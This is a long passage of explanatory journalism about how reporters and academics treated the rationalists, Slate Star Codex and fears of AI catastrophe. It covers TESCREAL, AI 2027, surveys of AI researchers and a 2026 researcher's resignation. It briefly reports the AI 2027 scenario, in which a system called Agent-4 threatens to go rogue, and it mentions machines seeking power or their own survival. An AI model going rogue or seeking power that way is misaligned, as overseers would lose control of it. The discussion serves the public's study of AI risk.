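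Metz has also used the religious theme for people who are eager to build AI. New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026) excerpts his article of 26 May 2026 about the cool reception of Pope Leo's warnings about AI in San Francisco. Metz interviewed Jeremy Nixon, a founder of a communal house for programmers, who described a generation of scientists that had shunned traditional religion in favour of technology. That article is hard to explain by a grudge against Slate Star Codex.

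### Profiles of the rationalists

Other reporters who covered the rationalists and AI did not share Metz's history with the blog. In *Rational Magic*, published in The New Atlantis in 2023, Tara Isabella Burton described people who had grown tired of rationalism and turned to ritual, tarot and meditation. She named Slate Star Codex as one of the movement's two main blogs. She wrote that its principle of open debate meant "tolerating the odd fascist, Nazi, or neoreactionary" in the comments, and mentioned Yarvin as one of them. She put the charge of hosting extremists fairly and included the rationalists' own reason for allowing them.

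Burton called AI risk Yudkowsky's "pet concern" and did not discuss whether it was justified. She objected that the rationalists had left something out of life. A former director at the Centre for Effective Altruism compared his time there to a vitamin deficiency. He had chosen friends for how useful they were in reducing existential risk, and reconsidered only after a long illness and depression. His experience might discourage someone from joining the movement, but it has no bearing on what AI will do.

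The harshest political coverage came from the Guardian. In June 2024 Jason Wilson and Ali Winston published the investigation "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". Bankman-Fried had founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. According to People of Color in Tech's *FTX Trustees Accuse Sam Bankman-Fried Of Funding A Group With Racist Ties* (2024), the bankrupt exchange's trustees alleged that nearly $5 million of misappropriated money had helped the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure buy Lighthaven, a conference venue. The racist ties were those of some speakers at conferences there, above all at Manifest, a gathering for people who bet on future events. Its organiser was Manifold, a betting site that Alexander had given a small grant when it was starting.

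An attendee replied in Quillette (2024) that the report was shabby, and pointed out that the programme had included a mathematics lecture, a lively debate on AI safety and a "night market" for rare items. A conference with such a programme could still invite racists. In the EA Forum discussion *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties*, several people listed factual errors, and some noted that the headline stated as fact what the trustees had only alleged in a lawsuit. One participant agreed that the reporters had got basic things wrong, but was frustrated that effective altruists were discussing little besides these errors when nobody had challenged the allegation that some speakers had ties to eugenicist and racist groups. The participant wanted the writer Richard Hanania kept well away from effective altruism, even if he used prediction markets.

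The participant was right, and the allegation is more serious for the organisers than a comment section is for a blogger, because anyone can post a comment but organisers choose their speakers. Still, it concerns only the people who ran one conference. The Guardian linked it to AI with the label "TESCREAL", an acronym coined by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres for seven ideologies, including rationalism and effective altruism. A reader who accepted the label could judge the fear of AI by the conference's guest list without reading any argument about AI.

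Andrew Marantz's "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", in the New Yorker of March 2024, was much friendlier. An effective altruist who recommended it found it honest, balanced and even funny, and noted that it took no position on the danger. Paul Crowley, who appears in it, complained that it focused on the people rather than their ideas. Burton's essay and Metz's article have the same limitation, which is usual in profiles, even friendly ones.

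### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave reporters something to write about other than personalities. A small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the forecasts, and Alexander turned them into a month-by-month story. Kevin Roose wrote about it in his Times column, which a Malaysian newspaper reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (The Star, 2025).

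Kokotajlo drew the forecast on a whiteboard for him. In it, AI becomes better than any human at writing code early in 2027. By the middle of the year it is a superhuman AI researcher, and by early 2028 it knows more than people do about building AI and can improve itself. Superintelligence follows soon after. In the story, a system called Agent-4 makes a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week and threatens to go rogue.

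Roose named Alexander and Astral Codex Ten in one sentence and said nothing about race or neoreaction. He did include facts that might make readers wary, such as Kokotajlo's 70% estimate of the chance of a catastrophe and the ties that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland had to effective altruism. As reasons to listen to them anyway, he cited Lifland's good record as a forecaster and Kokotajlo's 2021 post predicting the next five years of AI, several parts of which came true. Roose was still judging the forecast by its source, but by the part of the source's record most relevant to a forecast. Alexander had also used Kokotajlo's post as evidence in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he wrote that someone who missed its date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history.

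Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told Roose that the forecast did not seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". Roose himself expected powerful AI soon, but he doubted that a machine superhuman at coding would automatically pick up the other skills it needed. He also distrusted forecasts that assumed no bottlenecks, and wrote that the AI tools of the day could barely order a burrito. None of these objections depends on who wrote the scenario, and readers could check them as the technology developed.

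Ross Douthat, a conservative New York Times columnist and Slate Star Codex reader, questioned Kokotajlo at length in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*. He asked how the scenario would make society richer, whether robots would replace plumbers, why anyone should expect so much from systems that still made things up, and who would hold power afterwards. The title makes Kokotajlo sound like a prophet, but Douthat asked his questions as if the answers mattered. Later that month, Vice President Vance told Douthat he had read the scenario.

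Religious language therefore doesn't show that a reporter has dismissed the argument. Roose himself called Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher" in a profile that September, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). By 2026 the comparison was common. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) cites Torres and other scholars, and says rationalists and effective altruists debated AI's risks and embraced its "supernatural-sounding possibilities" long before most people had heard of them.

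### A dinner with Alexander

In March 2026, a decade after sending Sam Frank to meet the rationalists, Harper's covered them again in "Child's Play" by the essayist Sam Kriss. The article mainly satirizes young start-up founders, but it also describes a dinner with Alexander. A reader at The Motte had not expected it to "pivot from a Chinese-American Psycho to a dinner with Scott Alexander".

In the passage that introduces him, which Delight Springs' *Rationalists* (2026) reproduces, Kriss calls him a leading proponent of rationalism. Kriss says rationalism may be a major intellectual movement, "a nerdy Bay Area subculture" or a few groups of friends and lovers, depending on whom you ask. He writes that rationalists threw out all existing ways of acquiring knowledge, rebuilt everything on Bayes's theorem, and then discovered that a rogue AI might wipe out life on Earth, which has been their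 "overriding concern ever since". The passage does not mention the far right.

Kriss's joke gets the history wrong. Yudkowsky was worried about AI before he wrote the Sequences, so the fear didn't come from the method. The community's 2016 survey also suggests that AI wasn't everyone's overriding concern. Kriss's order of events implies that a few people talked themselves into the fear with a formula, which is an old criticism of the rationalists that has nothing to do with neoreaction.

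The table compares six of these pieces.

| Piece | Slate Star Codex or its author | Political charge | Arguments for AI risk | Uses the charge against AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, The New Atlantis, 2023 | Names the blog | Yes, about its commenters | Doesn't weigh them | No |
| Wilson and Winston, the Guardian, 2024 | Mainly about Lighthaven | Yes, about conference speakers | Doesn't weigh them | Indirectly, through "TESCREAL" |
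| Roose, in The Star, 2025 | Names Alexander and Astral Codex Ten | No | Weighs them | No |
| Douthat, The New York Times, 2025 | Mainly about Kokotajlo | No | Weighs them | No |
| Metz, the New York Times, 2025 | Mainly about Lighthaven | Yes, in a sentence on the community | Calls the concerns "near-religious" | Not where he reports the charge |
| Kriss, Harper's, 2026 | Introduces Alexander at length | Not in that introduction | Sums them up in a sentence there | Not in that introduction |

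These six pieces are a small, selective sample. All are prominent articles that rationalists or their critics argued about, and three come from one newspaper. They can't show how often ordinary news reports did any of these things.

The political charge appears in three pieces that don't weigh the arguments and in neither of the two that do. The assignments may explain this, since the first three pieces are about a community or a place and the other two are about a forecast. A reporter who visits Lighthaven will write about who goes there, and a columnist reviewing a forecast will ask whether it is right. Showing that the charge itself keeps reporters from weighing the arguments would take several profiles that leave it out and several reviews that include it.

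Book reviews show the same pattern. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, divided the book's case into three premises that the book argues for and two that it barely defends. The reviewer accepted about half of the case and had been arguing with Yudkowsky about the other half for years.

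### Fraud, a boardroom fight and killings

Reporters who had never heard of Slate Star Codex had other reasons to distrust people who worried about AI, most obviously the collapse of FTX. Bankman-Fried was the best-known effective altruist and had put some of his fortune into AI safety. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. Burton called the affair a major public relations hit for effective altruism. Metz's 2025 article lists race science among the complaints against the community, but he attributes its "damaged" reputation to the fraud.

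The fraud is also more relevant to AI risk than the blog's comment section is, because it involved one of the cause's largest donors, who had justified getting rich by the good he would do with the money. That is some reason to watch how believers in a great cause behave, though not to think the danger is imaginary.

Two weeks after the verdict, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Because some of the directors had links to effective altruism, many reporters described the affair as a failed coup by people who feared AI. Metz's account began with "board members with ties to the rationalist" movement, and the Catalan newspaper Ara quoted it years later in *Will AI lead us to extinction*. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said they had acted because Altman withheld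 information from them and misled them. If so, those reports overstated the role of fear of AI.

The Zizians were a small group of vegans and former rationalists around a blogger known as Ziz. They had fallen out with the rationalists' institutions by 2019. Prosecutors and police have since connected people in the group with several killings, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. Most reporters who covered the shooting had to explain rationalism, which many of their readers had never heard of. After that, writers who used the word "cult" could mean it literally. The journalist Max Read, who wrote about the group that year, noted that not everyone under the "broad Rationalist umbrella" was so intently focused on AI. In the same essay, he also connected the movement with OpenAI's near-collapse and Bankman-Fried's ambitions. This gave his readers three reasons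 to be suspicious of the movement, none of which involves Slate Star Codex.

Some of the scepticism had more ordinary causes. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three days after Metz's article on Lighthaven and five days before his interview with Davis. Garrison Lovely, who reported on the reaction for MIT Technology Review, writes in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that bugs and the sudden loss of older models overshadowed whatever progress GPT-5 had made, and that this seemed to undermine the doomers' case. "We don't know how to get there" probably sounded more convincing that week than it had in the spring. People had also grown used to the technology. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says that everyone in AI once seemed to be talking about extinction, but that people talked about it much less after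 they began using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties.

### ChatGPT and the scientists

AI risk had become a respectable subject for reasons that had little to do with rationalists. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and let anyone talk to a capable machine. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and it eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Hinton left Google in May. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, quoted in MIRI's *The Problem*, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with "pandemics and nuclear war" as a global priority. Hinton signed it, as did Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

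Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, began to warn of rogue AI that spring. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that people who would welcome machines replacing humanity were "playing dice with humanity's future". He wanted to criminalize building systems that could overpower people and were designed to have their own interests. Jacobin gave the argument a good deal of space, even though it is a socialist magazine critical of Silicon Valley and had strong political reasons to dismiss a fear that Thiel and Musk had helped to make famous.

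Some critics thought that reporters had become too credulous. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accuses campaigners of spreading panic with the help of the press. It complains in particular about a Times opinion article in which the technology critic Tristan Harris and his co-authors wrote that "we have summoned an alien intelligence". By 2023 the Times, which had published the profile of Slate Star Codex, was also printing warnings about AI that were more excitable than most of what Alexander wrote.

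In 2023, coverage of AI risk became more frequent and more respectful than ever before, even though the 2021 profile was easy to find and the rationalists were at a low point after FTX. This timing is the best evidence against a large effect of the blog's reputation on the press. A smaller effect is still possible, since nobody knows how the same reporters would have written without the profile. Comparing coverage before and after November 2022 also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of FTX's bankruptcy, because both happened that month.

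Fear of AI has also not come to look right-wing, as the commenter at Astral Codex Ten had worried it would in January 2025. Most of the pressure on people who fear AI has come from the right. By early 2026 David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, was including the head of Anthropic in a group of "committed leftists" and "doomers". That September the left-wing magazine The Nation printed a warning by Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

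## How academics treated the rationalists and AI risk

The economist Glen Weyl attacked the rationalists for several months in 2021 and then withdrew his attacks. Weyl had written *Radical Markets* with the legal scholar Eric Posner and founded RadicalxChange, a network of people who want to redesign markets and voting. On 5 October he published a retraction, *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism* (2021), in which he admitted to sharing hostile articles about the rationalists and adding snide comments. He also had important disagreements with religious fundamentalists and ethno-nationalists, but had never singled them out in this way.

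His real target had been Silicon Valley. He thought the technology industry had become the world's greatest unaccountable concentration of power, and he had treated the rationalists as its epitome. He now called this a confusion. Rationalists are people who read certain blogs and go to meetups, while Silicon Valley consists of companies and their investors. The two groups overlap, but many people in the industry are much less intellectual than the rationalists and try to enrich themselves "with ruthless pragmatism". Readers of the Times profile eight months earlier could easily have made the same mistake, since Metz had presented the blog as a way to understand how technology's leaders think.

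Weyl also had a new explanation for why rationalists and neoreactionaries keep turning up in the same places. He thought both groups were competing to supply Silicon Valley with an ideology, and compared them to rivals in a niche sport, who all know each other without being on the same team. On this view, rationalists mix with neoreactionaries for fear of losing their audience to them. That may be true of the community, but it doesn't fit Alexander very well, since he said in his 2014 email that he learned things from neoreactionaries and wanted to spread some of their ideas.

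Weyl kept some of his criticisms. His distaste for most rationalist writing had grown, and he still found many of the arguments in the hostile articles reasonable. From reading a few dozen of the most cited posts, he had the impression that rationalists drew on a narrower range of influences than the required courses at a university like Stanford. He also thought they were less diverse than the technology industry. But he called their concern about the risks of technology "salutary" and saw them as possible allies in limiting the race to invest in AI. He put "AI" in quotation marks, so he may not have shared their idea of what it could become.

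### Seven ideologies and eugenics

Gebru and Torres grouped seven movements together, unlike Weyl, who had separated two. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres spent ten years in the movement they criticise, and worked on AI safety. "The TESCREAL bundle" appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024, about a year after Gebru and Torres began using the acronym. Besides transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, it covers extropianism, an early libertarian form of transhumanism; singularitarianism, the belief that self-improving AI will soon transform the world; cosmism, the hope of spreading posthuman minds through the universe; and longtermism, the view that the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today.

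Gebru and Torres begin their argument with Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to a guide to the paper by the organisation Globaia, they describe modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose to improve themselves and the state no longer forces them to.

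The paper then traces this inheritance through people who belonged to several of the groups. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were active extropians in the 1990s. Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong, and Bostrom helped to found longtermism. The paper cites 1996 messages from the extropians' mailing list in which leading members ranked races by intelligence. Others on the list worried that the media would call them racists.

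Third, Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes survive. They describe an obsession with IQ among rationalists and accuse leading figures of citing Charles Murray with approval. They also report that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people by their expected value to the long-term future. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, said that a candidate would have lost points for an IQ of 100 and gained them only for an IQ above 120.

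The fourth step connects these ideologies to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do. In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres said that the profit motive is at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies, and that DeepMind's founders started it because they already believed superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. Without these ideologies, Torres said, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now."

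*The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, describes the result as systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, built by people who use the language of safety to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, rather than try to build AGI. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue, told Hendrix that engineers have a much better chance of understanding and controlling a system that only diagnoses disease, for example.

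Slate Star Codex has at most a small part in this. Globaia's guide follows the paper's table of who belongs to which ideology and lists Alexander as an "influential Rationalist writer", but doesn't name the blog. The argument relies mostly on Huxley, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and would change little if Alexander had never written anything.

### What ancestry can show

Gebru and Torres's conclusion doesn't depend on their history of who first wanted to build a machine meant to do everything. Engineers can test a diagnostic system because they know what it is for, but nobody can list all the situations that an all-purpose machine will face, and that is a reason for caution. Yudkowsky's position is close to theirs, since he too thinks that nobody should build such a machine at present.

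But Torres does use the history against people who fear AI. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind their concern for safety. Torres also lists predictions that Yudkowsky got wrong. In 1996, when he was still a teenager, Yudkowsky expected the singularity in 2021, and he later expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. These failures are much more relevant than eugenics to whether anyone should trust his forecasts, but they don't show whether a superintelligent machine would be safe.

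The usual objection to judging a belief by its origins is that a belief can have disreputable origins and still be true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in AI. David Thorstad, the philosopher who wrote the case against Alexander on human biodiversity, also distinguishes an idea's origins from the arguments for it. In the podcast episode *David Thorstad*, he told Pierson and Gibert that longtermism grew partly out of transhumanism, by way of the extropians and the rationalists. He added that this doesn't mean the ideas lack supporting arguments, and called the main argument for longtermism "decent", although he rejects its conclusion.

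A belief's ancestry matters more if it is the *only* reason people hold the belief. Torres's claim about DeepMind's founders is well supported, but the larger claim that nobody would otherwise be discussing AGI is doubtful. Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950, decades before the extropians, and the scientists who founded the field of AI a few years later hoped to reproduce every feature of intelligence.

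Other critics object to the label. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether it is informative, and treats cosmism as a near-synonym of extropianism. Some left-wing futurists have called the idea a conspiracy theory that links people who disagree about politics. Marc Andreessen is the most awkward case. According to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, his Twitter profile once described him as a "TESCREAList", yet he despises the fear of AI. Torres answers that people who want to speed up AI and people who want to slow it down have nearly identical visions of the far future. That may be true, but then readers can't infer from the label what somebody thinks about AI risk.

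*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) surveys the quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and those in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and separates several of the accusations. It reports that some ethics researchers think the TESCREAL ideologies undermine both the moral and the intellectual legitimacy of alignment. A group's history may be a good moral reason not to let it speak for humanity or spend public money, but it doesn't affect the answer to the technical question of whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

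### Whose harms count

A field's origins could also affect what it studies. Silva and Serena Oduro test this in *Whose Safety?* (2026), using 69,290 papers from ten conferences on AI and its ethics between 2020 and 2025. Research on safety grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, overtaking ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro attribute this neglect to the field's roots in eugenics. Their account of those roots cites Gebru and Torres and mentions neither Slate Star Codex nor the Times. By 2026, scholars who wanted to connect AI safety with racism could cite a journal article instead of a blog's comment section.

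The figures are less striking than they look because of how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They had a language model read each title and abstract and assign the paper to exactly one class. They defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore go under ethics, so the count of safety papers about race was bound to be low. They acknowledged this, calling the definitions their main design decision. The definitions have less effect on another of their findings, which concerns wording. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in terms of safety.

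Even that doesn't establish the cause. Geoffrey Hinton told Rolling Stone in 2023 that he considered machines replacing humanity a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Someone who agrees with him might never write about race for that reason, without being influenced by eugenics. One could separate the two explanations by comparing safety researchers who came through the rationalists with those who didn't. If the history were responsible, the first group should neglect race more.

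In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar complaint with a different argument. They argue that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Bias and privacy would then belong to the field as much as extinction does, and researchers would have to judge each project on its merits. Their argument doesn't depend on any view about where the field came from.

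### A close community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, also published in First Monday in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the AI safety community sustains itself through four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Each activity supports the others. For example, a student might read about AI on a forum, take career advice from the same people, join a technology company, and post research on the forum for the next student to read.

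Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the community large sums of money. Without looking into the ideas behind the money, some computer science professors had accepted grants that freed them from teaching. Ahmed kept meeting people in effective altruist merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. The researchers wondered whether the community would survive another year. Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed, but by 2024 Ahmed thought the community was bigger than ever.

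The study describes how beliefs spread. By design, it does not test whether the beliefs are true or examine other communities in depth, so it is hard to tell how unusual this one is; physicists, for example, also have jargon and prizes. The findings still matter to anyone who relies on expert opinion, because people who all learned something from the same forum are not independent witnesses. In the earlier example, one rationalist's warning raised a reader's estimate from 5% to about 14%. A second, independent warning would raise it to about 32%, but a warning that only repeated the first would not change it.

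Some researchers have treated this as a problem to fix. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's study, which it credits with noticing how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation. The paper proposes a code of conduct requiring researchers to publish their materials and explain how others can verify the results, so that outsiders could challenge a claim without knowing anyone involved. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people worried about AI escaped the burdens of academia by building their own institutions, and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

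Insularity can also leave a shared assumption unexamined. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, identifies one in the alignment writing associated with LessWrong. They call it the axiom of rational convergence, roughly the idea that people who reasoned well enough would end up agreeing. If so, designers could aim an AI at whatever everyone would agree on. The authors prefer to assume that disagreement will last, and compare this to choosing between two consistent geometries. They name the rationalists and dispute one of their premises without bringing in the politics of the blogs.

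### Thorstad's other criticism

Thorstad is the best example of a scholar who distrusts both the rationalists' dealings with race science and their estimates of existential risk (the risk of events that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). *Blog update* (Thorstad, 2024) lists his posts on human biodiversity as one series and summarises five academic papers separately. None of the five abstracts mentions Alexander or race.

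Two of the papers concern the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. "Against the singularity hypothesis" disputes the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks its defenders assume too much about growth, because good ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. In the other paper, he examines theorems meant to prove that a wide variety of machines would seek power, since power is useful for almost any goal. He raises five challenges and concludes that the theorems don't prove it. Machines might still seek power, but anyone who expects them to would need other grounds.

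"High risk, low reward" is about the value of preventing extinction. Advocates often say that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically important. Thorstad argues that the first claim undermines the second, as a simple model shows. Suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction and that every century humanity survives is worth the same. If the risk is 20%, humanity will survive four more centuries on average, and abolishing the risk for this century alone raises that to five. If the risk is 1%, the figures are 99 and 100. Either way, the gain is one century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a whole century if the risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

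Avoiding this conclusion requires assuming that the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, humanity will last an average of 1,000 centuries, counting this one, if it survives this century, and the same one-point cut is worth ten centuries. Thorstad has examined several reasons for expecting such a fall in risk, including the settlement of space and growing human wisdom, and finds them unconvincing. People who worry about AI also argue that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect humanity from all other dangers. This argument depends on machines becoming enormously capable, which Thorstad disputes in his paper on the singularity.

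The model doesn't imply that a catastrophe is less likely, and it matters only to people who care mainly about distant generations. An AI that killed everyone would kill more than eight billion people now alive. Thorstad noted in the podcast interview that advocates increasingly argue that people don't need to be longtermists to worry about AI.

He also said that existential risk is not very high and that the focus on it has done harm. In his view, discussions of AI safety on internet forums spread into academic and public debate and made it harder to regulate immediate problems, such as fraud and deepfake pornography. Weyl had hoped the rationalists would help restrain the industry, though he also disliked their writing. Their shared dislike of the blogs can't explain why the two men differ about strategy.

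The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major supporter of work on existential risk, paid for Thorstad's paper on power-seeking, so at least one funder was willing to support a critic. A reader signing as mhendric complained that the movement's leading organisations had briefly acknowledged his papers and then ignored them. If that is right, rationalists and effective altruists are not the only ones who have been ignored.

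### What AI researchers say when asked

Surveying AI researchers is a more direct way to find out why experts doubt the danger. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% (111 people) answered. Two-thirds were academics, about 16% worked in industry and about 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

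The respondents said how far they agreed with nine statements. Field found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. The other doubts were that AGI is too far away to worry about (42%), that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (37%), and that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves (35%). Field warned that opinions of this kind change quickly, and the first figure in particular is probably out of date.

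None of the nine statements was about the people who warn about AI risk. Field took the statements from 42 interviews that Vael Gates conducted with AI researchers, choosing the most common objections. The omission is weak evidence that researchers seldom volunteer the messengers' reputation as a reason for doubt. It is weak because Gates invited discussion of the arguments by presenting them and asking the interviewees what they thought. Some may also have been reluctant to admit that they judge an idea by who believes it.

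Field also let respondents answer in their own words and published a selection of the answers. Some respondents complained that people imagine machines as they are in films, and one thought the real danger was "evil corporations". Another compared a reading supplied with the survey to the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by extrapolating the growth of computing power. This comes closest to an objection to the people warning about AI, but the respondent was objecting to the method of extrapolation. None of the published answers mentioned Slate Star Codex, race or neoreaction.

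Many respondents knew little about the rationalists' ideas. Field found that about 77% had at most heard of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. The idea that machines with different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival, was better known, but 63% were still unfamiliar with it. Respondents who knew that idea were less likely to think the risks of AI were overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

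Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the research. Or people who find the danger implausible may not bother to read about it. More relevant here, a researcher who had heard bad things about the rationalists might avoid their writing, and so appear in the survey as unfamiliar with the concepts. Field's data can't separate these explanations.

The survey had most of what a better test would need. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four readings, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention AGI, then asked about the nine statements again. Opinions barely changed. But only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each reading, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. With a larger sample, the same design could show whether hearing criticism of the rationalists first makes Russell's warning less convincing.

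Field also cites a much larger survey of thousands of conference authors by AI Impacts, a research group with roots among the rationalists. Roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. That is too many researchers for all of them to belong to a small circle of blog readers, so their answers are some evidence that the fear no longer depends on that circle.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, avoided the problem of fixed options by studying what experts said in long interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to break each argument into its premises, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. In a September 2026 revision, they compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction and found that 82% contradicted each other. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and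 what would cause what, and much less about present facts or values.

One pair was the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI assistants to block hostile AIs much as a filter blocks spam, and thinks people will fix problems as they arise. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require software that never makes an error, and people might have no chance to recover from the first failure.

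The interviews rarely included attacks on the motives of people who warn of catastrophe, or claims that their warnings are a religion. But Koçak and colleagues note that they analysed the reasons people expressed, which may differ from the reasons that persuaded those people. For example, a guest who privately despised the rationalists would probably still answer Fridman's question about extinction by talking about spam filters.

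## The 2026 argument over who is warning about AI

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Within days, people were arguing about his friends and their funders as well as the warning.

Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires most of its abilities. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely feared it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Duncan, the software engineer whose essay on the rationalists appeared eight days later, notes that Coxon gave up his equity by leaving two months before it vested.

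Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received. A view only means that a post appeared on someone's screen, so fewer people than that saw the posts, but very few warnings about AI had ever been seen so widely.

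Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan to keep building AI. More than two dozen members of Congress called for action. This is good evidence that the people building AI were frightened of it, though they could still have been wrong.

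### A planned campaign

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the suspicion that followed almost at once. The researcher Parker Thayer found that well-known AI "doomers" had shared the thread within minutes of Coxon posting it. Thayer called it the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied that the groundwork for "this psy op" had long been in preparation.

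Thayer's main evidence was financial. Coefficient Giving distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn partly funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both organisations support work on AI risk, and both men have invested in Anthropic. Critics suspected that public fear would lead to rules so expensive to follow that only rich companies such as Anthropic could afford to comply.

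The investments are a conflict of interest that readers should know about. The early sharing is much weaker evidence, because people who fear AI follow one another and would have passed on such a thread without instructions. The theory also does not easily explain why Coxon began by accusing Anthropic of recklessness, or why the most radical proposal that followed in Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders, was to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would stop Anthropic from doing what its investors are paying for.

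Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked on human-level machines for decades, offered a milder version in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He thought Coxon's fear was sincere, but that Coxon had feared AI before joining either company and had chosen when to speak out with the help of an effective altruist network. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) added that a public relations firm, DEY., was booking his interviews, though Coxon had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. The report relies on unnamed sources, one of whom also said the firm had booked Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

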